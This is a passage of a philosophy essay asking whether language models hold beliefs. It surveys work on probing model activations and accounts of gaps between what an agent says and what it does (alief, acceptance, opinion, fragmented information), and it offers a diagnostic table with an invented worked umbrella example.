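Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever come closest to an answer-first view of language models. In *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025), they start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They argue that these abilities are linked to others, since something that answers a question must know things, and something that knows things has beliefs. By following these links, they conclude that ChatGPT has a complete mind, with beliefs, desires and intentions. They reject the common reply that a model is "just" completing text, because completing text doesn't rule out doing other things too, just as a van Gogh is both pigment in oil and a work of art.

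The argument depends on its first step, that ChatGPT gives an answer. Critics can deny this and still accept that it produces text that looks like one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if whatever produces them has certain intentions, and that a model can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, Kripke's principle doesn't apply to a model, because the model has not assented to anything.

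A less drastic possibility is that a model's words mean something but don't express any belief of its own. A photocopy of a weather report still means that it will rain, though the photocopier has no beliefs about the weather. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the idea that even new text from a model can inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. They also raise a difficulty for this idea, which is that models sometimes introduce new names for new things, and no earlier human text could have given those names their reference. This is easier to explain if the model has something like intentions.

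Evans's observation fits language models well even if nobody settles these disputes. When a model estimates the risk of kidney disease for a patient it has never come across, it can't be reporting a stored opinion about him. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgements. A neural network would hold standing beliefs in its *weights*, the numbers fixed by its training, and active judgements in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. The weights might hold the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but the patient's risk exists only in the activations, so the model has to judge it again in a second context window.

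### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the activations. In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief, which Friedman and Duede (2026) describe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. The rain examples in the table are not theirs.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
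|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is generally correct. | It marks "It is raining" as true when the text describes a downpour. |
| Coherence | It fits with the system's other representations. | It doesn't also mark "It is not raining" as true. |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects. | It marks truths about rain and truths about geography alike. |
| Use | The system relies on it to produce output. | Changing it changes what the model writes. |

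To find such a representation, researchers train a small program called a *probe*. They give it the activations that a model produces for sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled true or false, and test it on new sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that one early kind of probe, trained only on affirmative sentences, failed on sentences containing "not", so it had probably not found a representation of truth. Later studies of larger models had more success, and in some of them researchers changed what a model treated as true by changing its activations. Friedman and Duede report that researchers still have no consensus.

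The criterion of use connects this work to choices and answers, but a representation that affects only answers could meet it. A stricter test would change a model's internal representation of rain and check whether both its answer and its decision about the umbrella changed. If only the answer changed, the representation would resemble Juliet's professed opinion.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. A couple planning an outdoor wedding may hire a tent and plan every detail as if it will rain, even though they think a dry day is more likely. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so it could pass many of the same tests as belief. Unlike belief, it changes with the stakes. If the tent were very expensive, the couple might plan for sunshine even with no new forecast.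 Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to observe models in many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes separately. Goldstein and Levinstein are more hopeful about examining a model's internals, which researchers can access far better than a person's.

### When the answer and the choice are both text

A parrot could learn to say "It's raining" without learning to fetch an umbrella, so when a person does both, a belief about the rain is a good explanation. A sceptic can object that this doesn't carry over to a language model, whose answer and choice are both text from a system trained to continue human writing. In that writing, people who say it is raining usually take umbrellas, so a model could reproduce the connection without having any belief about the weather.

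Some invented figures illustrate how much difference this could make. Suppose an agent with a belief about the rain gives an answer and a choice that match 95% of the time. A person with no such belief would match half the time by chance, so each match favours belief by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. If a model that merely imitated text would match 90% of the time, each match by a model favours belief by only 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06 to 1. Ten independent matches would favour belief by about 600 to 1 in the person but by less than 2 to 1 in the model. A mismatch would count against belief by 10 to 1 in the person but by only 2 to 1 in the model.

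The sceptic's point is weaker when imitation requires judging the particular case. The patients in Smolin and Wilder's study differed in age, symptoms and history, and the strongest models' screening decisions changed in line with the probabilities they gave. To imitate a doctor that well, a model must work out something about how ill each patient is and use it for both responses. An interpretationist would call that a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny this, because the agreement doesn't show that the model has the intentions they require.

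Experimenters can also make an imitator's choices match its answers less often by breaking the usual connection between words and actions. They could tell the model that it loses points for staying dry, or that an umbrella in this game lets the rain through and keeps the sun off. A model that repeats what people usually write would say that it is raining and take the umbrella, while one that uses its view of the weather to pursue the stated goal would also say that it is raining but leave the umbrella behind.

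## What does a mismatch reveal about the agent?

An agent that says "It's raining" and leaves without its umbrella may have a single view of the weather and some reason not to act on it. Or it may have two states of mind about the rain, one behind its answer and another behind its choice. Philosophers have proposed several such pairs, and an observer can often tell the pairs apart by what makes the mismatch go away.

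### Automatic reactions

The glass-floored walkway at the Grand Canyon is about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. One visitor, too frightened to approach the transparent centre, gripped the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that people who step onto the walkway fully believe it is safe. They say so and would bet on it. She attributes their fear to a different state, which she calls an *alief*. An alief is a cluster of associations triggered by something in the person's surroundings or thoughts, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to move. On the walkway, these are the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to get off. *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008) describes an alief more simply as an innate or habitual tendency to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

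One of Gendler's examples is close to the umbrella case. She had flown to a meeting without her wallet and borrowed cash from a friend. While telling him she didn't have her wallet, she searched her bag for it so she could put the money away. She can't have forgotten it was missing, because she was saying so at the time. Doubt doesn't explain the search either. Somebody who says it won't rain may hesitate to leave an umbrella at home because they aren't certain, but Gendler wasn't checking her bag in case the wallet was there after all.

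An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues suggests that a word alone can set off such a reaction. People watched an experimenter pour sugar from one container into two bottles. They then labelled one bottle as table sugar and the other "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and many were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with sugar from the second. They didn't believe the bottle contained poison, and the label gave them no reason to imagine it did.

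Andy Egan raised the worry that an alief is only a thought, a feeling and an urge that occur together. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that it has three parts. She suggests that beliefs and desires may even develop out of simpler clusters like these. The dispute makes little difference to an observer of a mismatch, because on either view something other than its beliefs moved the agent. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs are real but thinks they explain fewer cases than Gendler claims.

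A more serious rival is what the philosopher H. H. Price called half-belief. Price described a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but goes under it if he is about to miss a train. He seems to believe that ladders bring bad luck only when avoiding them is little trouble. Gendler doubts that fear on a glass bridge would disappear so easily. She thinks she would cross if her child were in danger on the other side, but would still hesitate and shudder. She is guessing about her own behaviour, but an observer could test the idea. Raising the stakes should remove a half-belief entirely but leave traces of an alief.

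### Acceptance

A couple who plan their wedding as if it will rain, although they expect a dry day, have *accepted* a proposition they don't believe. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context but not in another where it is just as relevant. He distinguishes accepting something from merely supposing or pretending it is true. L. Jonathan Cohen, quoted in Keith Frankish's *Mind and Supermind*, defines accepting p as adopting a policy of using p as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context.

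One objection is that decision theory already explains the couple's behaviour. If their credence in rain is 0.3 and a tent is worth hiring at any credence above 0.1, they should hire it, and acceptance adds nothing to the explanation. Frankish calls a similar problem for all-or-nothing beliefs the Bayesian challenge. He answers that a policy of using p as a premise consists of the agent's underlying credences and desires, so the two explanations describe the same agent at different levels and don't compete.

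The two explanations can still predict different choices. Suppose the couple could also hire heaters, which are worth the money only if the chance of rain is above 0.6. A couple that worked out each decision from a credence of 0.3 would hire the tent and refuse the heaters. A couple that planned everything on the premise that it would rain would hire both. The second couple would spend too much on heaters, but they wouldn't have to recalculate for each decision.

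### Opinions

An agent can act on something it accepts but doesn't believe. It can also sincerely say something that has little to do with how it acts, which Daniel Dennett's account of opinions explains. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagines a diner who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The question is absurd, but Dennett thinks people constantly face similar demands to put vague wants and convictions into exact words.

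Dennett distinguishes beliefs from *opinions*, which Frankish (2007), in *If you want my opinion*, describes as reflective personal commitments to the truth of a sentence. People often form an opinion because somebody has asked. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires directly predict what people do, whereas opinions show only in what they say. An agent could therefore commit itself to the sentence "It's raining" while a separate belief determined whether it picked up the umbrella.

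Frankish objects that this gives opinions too small a role in the mind. He thinks people can reason from their opinions and act on the result. In a review of Frankish's book, Toribio explains that an opinion, as Frankish understands it, includes commitments to think and act as well as to assert. But Frankish concedes part of Dennett's point. He grants that few people are involved enough in politics for their political opinions to affect much besides their conversation, and he suspects people hold strong opinions partly for comfort, prestige and a sense of belonging.

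The two views differ most clearly when the agent has time to think. If Frankish is right, an agent that stops to reason about whether to take an umbrella should use its opinion that it is raining. If opinions show only in speech, extra time should make little difference to what the agent chooses.

### Information for one task and not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, conclude that people can have information that is available for one task and not for another. For example, most people have to think when asked whether any English word ends in "mt", although they know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. If someone had told them that "dreamt" ends in "mt", they might have replied that they already knew that. Elga and Rayo compare this with a phone book sorted by name, which contains the information needed to find out whose number is 545-3899 but is almost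 useless for finding it.

They represent such an agent with an *access table*, which lists the information available to it in each kind of situation. The agent should then maximise expected utility using the credences for the situation it is in. For the agent at the door, an invented table might be:

| Task | Credence in rain |
|---|---|
| Answering a question about the weather | 0.9 |
| Picking up what it needs for work | 0.1 |

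If the agent's threshold for taking the umbrella is 0.2, it says "Yes" and leaves the umbrella. Each response is correct given the credence that produced it. Averaging the two credences would give 0.5, which wrongly predicts that the agent takes the umbrella.

Elga and Rayo use the example of a witness to a crime to show why no simpler description of an agent's beliefs is adequate. In line-ups, the witness confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces, but with a police artist she confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless one. If she were merely unsure about the beard, she would hesitate. Saying she believes both that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't is also inadequate, because that would be equally true of a second witness who picked beardless men in line-ups and described a bearded man to the artist.

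An agent's choice sometimes reflects better information than what it says it believes. Competent cyclists usually start a right turn by steering left, but most of them would say they start by steering right if asked to explain how to turn.

Critics object that an access table may be only a list of what the agent does, with a new row added whenever the agent does something unexpected. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows must be narrow enough to capture the agent's behaviour but broad enough to describe it systematically. They don't give an exact rule for how broad a row should be, so an observer could still explain away a failed prediction by splitting a row afterwards.

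Another suggestion is that the agent has no belief about the matter until something prompts one. In Elga and Rayo's example, Jack can't name the person in flat 23-H but immediately says "23-H" if asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden. Perhaps he forms the belief only when he hears her name, but something in his mind must still explain why he can then give the flat number so quickly. If the explanation is a memory, a theory of his mind still has to specify which questions make him recall it.

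In *Rationality, Folk Psychology and the Belief-Opinion Distinction*, Gozzano proposes to handle puzzling irrationality by revising the assumption that agents are rational, without positing gaps or boundaries within the mind. This conflicts with Elga and Rayo's account less than it appears to, since they say that the rows of an access table need not correspond to separate parts of the mind.

### A diagnostic table

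An observer can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by changing one thing at a time. The table gives the predictions of eight explanations for an agent that says "Yes, it's raining" and leaves its umbrella at home. These predictions are inferred from the accounts above and in earlier sections, not taken from a published result.

Changing the stakes means making it worse to get wet. Removing the audience means nobody whose reaction matters to the agent will learn its answer. Rewording the question means asking about the same proposition in different words. Each cell describes what happens to the mismatch unless it mentions the answer or the choice.

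| Explanation | Change the stakes | Remove the audience | Ask just before the choice | Repeat many times | Reword the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different thresholds | Ends once getting wet is bad enough | No change | No change | Recurs when the credence is between the thresholds | Asking for a percentage gives a number between the thresholds |
| Missing desire or means-end belief | Ends if the agent didn't mind getting wet; continues if it thinks the umbrella is useless | No change | No change | Recurs whenever it rains | No change |
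| Changed information | Little change | No change | Ends, because the answer changes | Occurs only when news arrives between the answer and the choice | No change |
| Insincere or pressured answer | Little change unless more depends on the answer | Ends, because the answer changes | Continues if the audience is there | Recurs under the same pressure | Continues while the same answer is convenient |
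| Adopted role | Little change while the role lasts | May continue, since people can stay in a role when alone | Continues if the question comes within the role | Recurs with the role | Ends if the question makes the agent answer as itself |
| Automatic reaction | Becomes rarer, but slips or hesitation remain | No change | May become rarer, but can occur even as the agent speaks | Recurs, then fades if a new habit forms | The answer stays the same |
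| Information available to only one task | Little change | No change | Ends if answering makes the information available to the choice | Recurs in the same direction | May end if the new words call up different information |
| No stable belief | The choice shifts on average but still varies | No change | Becomes rarer if the choice follows the new answer | Occurs in both directions | Answers vary about as much as when the wording stays the same |

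The table has no row for acceptance because acceptance would respond to these changes in much the same way as a different threshold. Telling the two apart requires a further choice, like the one about the heaters. An opinion in Dennett's sense would mostly behave like information the agent can use only for answering questions, except that asking the agent just before it chooses should not reduce the mismatch.

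### One mismatch worked through

Suppose an agent's housemate asks at breakfast whether it is raining. On each of 40 wet mornings, the agent looks out of the window and says "Yes", but on 30 of them it leaves its umbrella at home. On dry mornings it says "No" and also leaves the umbrella at home. The umbrella is light, so the agent should take it whenever its credence in rain is above 0.2.

These repetitions count against the idea that the agent has no stable belief. If its answers and choices came from the same shifting range of credences, about three-quarters of those credences must have been below 0.2, because it left the umbrella behind on three-quarters of wet mornings. It should then have said "No" on about 30 mornings, but it never did.

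Next, the housemate rewords the question and asks for a percentage, making clear that the agent should answer as itself. The agent says at least 80% each time, well above its threshold for taking the umbrella, so neither a difference in thresholds nor role-playing explains the mismatch. The agent gives the same answers in a private notebook, so pressure from the housemate is an unlikely cause.

On ten more wet mornings, the agent wears a suit that rain would ruin, and it still leaves the umbrella behind on seven of them. Each time, it feels the rain at the gate, groans and goes back for the umbrella, so it evidently wants to stay dry and thinks the umbrella will help. Ten mornings are too few to show whether the suit made it slightly more careful.

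Finally, the housemate asks at the door instead of at breakfast. On 20 wet mornings the agent says "Yes" every time and leaves the umbrella behind on only four of them. If it had been getting new information on its way to the door, it would have changed its answer there.

Two explanations remain. The agent may have a routine of picking up its keys and walking out, regardless of what it believes about the weather. Or it may be able to use its information about the rain to answer questions but not to decide what to carry. The question at the door would help in either case, by interrupting the routine or by making the information available for that decision.

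The observer can separate the two explanations by changing the routine without mentioning the weather. On wet mornings, the housemate gives the agent a list of things it might carry, such as a newspaper, a scarf and an umbrella, and asks it to tick the ones it wants. Ticking a list isn't part of the routine, so if the routine caused the agent to leave the umbrella behind, it should now tick the umbrella nearly every time. If the agent doesn't use its information about rain when deciding what to carry, it should leave the umbrella unticked about as often as it left it behind.

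Reading the word "umbrella" might remind the agent of the rain, as Beatrice Ogden's name reminds Jack of her flat. But the umbrella by the door should have been at least as good a reminder, and it rarely worked. The observer must also decide in advance that ticking a list and picking things up count as the same task. Otherwise, a defender of divided information could explain any result by giving the list its own row in the access table.

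### What happens to the belief

Suppose an agent says it expects rain, then leaves without its umbrella. If it walked past the umbrella out of routine, it still expects rain, and its answer accurately reported that belief. The same is true if it has different thresholds for stating a belief and acting on it, has no desire to stay dry, or doesn't believe the umbrella would keep it dry. If its information changed after it answered, the answer was accurate at the time, but the agent no longer has that belief.

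An insincere answer misreports what the agent believes, but it may still be true. For example, a parent who wrongly thinks it is raining and tells the children it's dry is lying, even though the statement is true. An answer given in a role belongs to the character, so if it differs from what the agent thinks, it misleads only someone who takes it as the agent's own.

If an agent can use some information only when choosing, or only when stating its beliefs, it may have two steady credences that predict its behaviour well, but it has no single credence. An agent without a stable belief has only a range of credences, so an observer can report at most their average and spread. Schwitzgebel would call some divided agents in-between believers.

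Philosophers who define belief by action would dispute the conclusion about routines, since the agent left its umbrella behind on three-quarters of wet mornings. Gendler would look at all of its conduct, including how it would bet and how it goes back as soon as it notices. Her description fits the invented evidence better, because a belief that the day was dry would not explain why the agent groans at the gate and turns round.

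Not all the rows apply easily to language models. Gendler defines an alief as a state in the brain of a conscious subject, and typical ones include a feeling. The nearest equivalent in a model would be a trained response that a prompt triggers regardless of what the model has worked out. The row on information available to only one task is easier to apply, because an experimenter can include the model's earlier answer in the context when the model chooses. Two Llama models followed their own rankings more closely after such a reminder.

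### Several causes at once

The table is easiest to use when a mismatch has one cause, but many have more. Suppose a parent with a credence of 0.3 in rain wants the children to go outside, says "No" when they ask if it will rain, and takes a light umbrella. Asked again without the children there, the parent still says "No", because 0.3 is too low for a "Yes". An observer would conclude that the children had no effect on the answer. Asking for a percentage might show that they did, if the parent says 5% in front of them and 30% alone. The pressure and the difference in thresholds are each enough to produce the mismatch, so it remains when only one of them is removed.

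A test can also remove a mismatch without revealing its cause. The agent that kept forgetting its umbrella took it on 16 of the 20 wet mornings when the housemate asked at the door, a match rate of 80%, but the rate was 25% on the 40 mornings when the housemate asked only at breakfast. An experimenter who always asked at the door would report that the agent usually acts on what it says, even though asking there produced most of the agreement.

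An experimenter can measure how asking an agent about its beliefs affects its choice by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to ask before the agent chooses, then comparing its choices on the two kinds of morning. Asking just after the choice doesn't affect that choice, but the agent may then change its answer to justify what it did. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid both problems by asking for the choice and the belief in separate context windows, although the stated belief then comes from a different instance than the one that chose.
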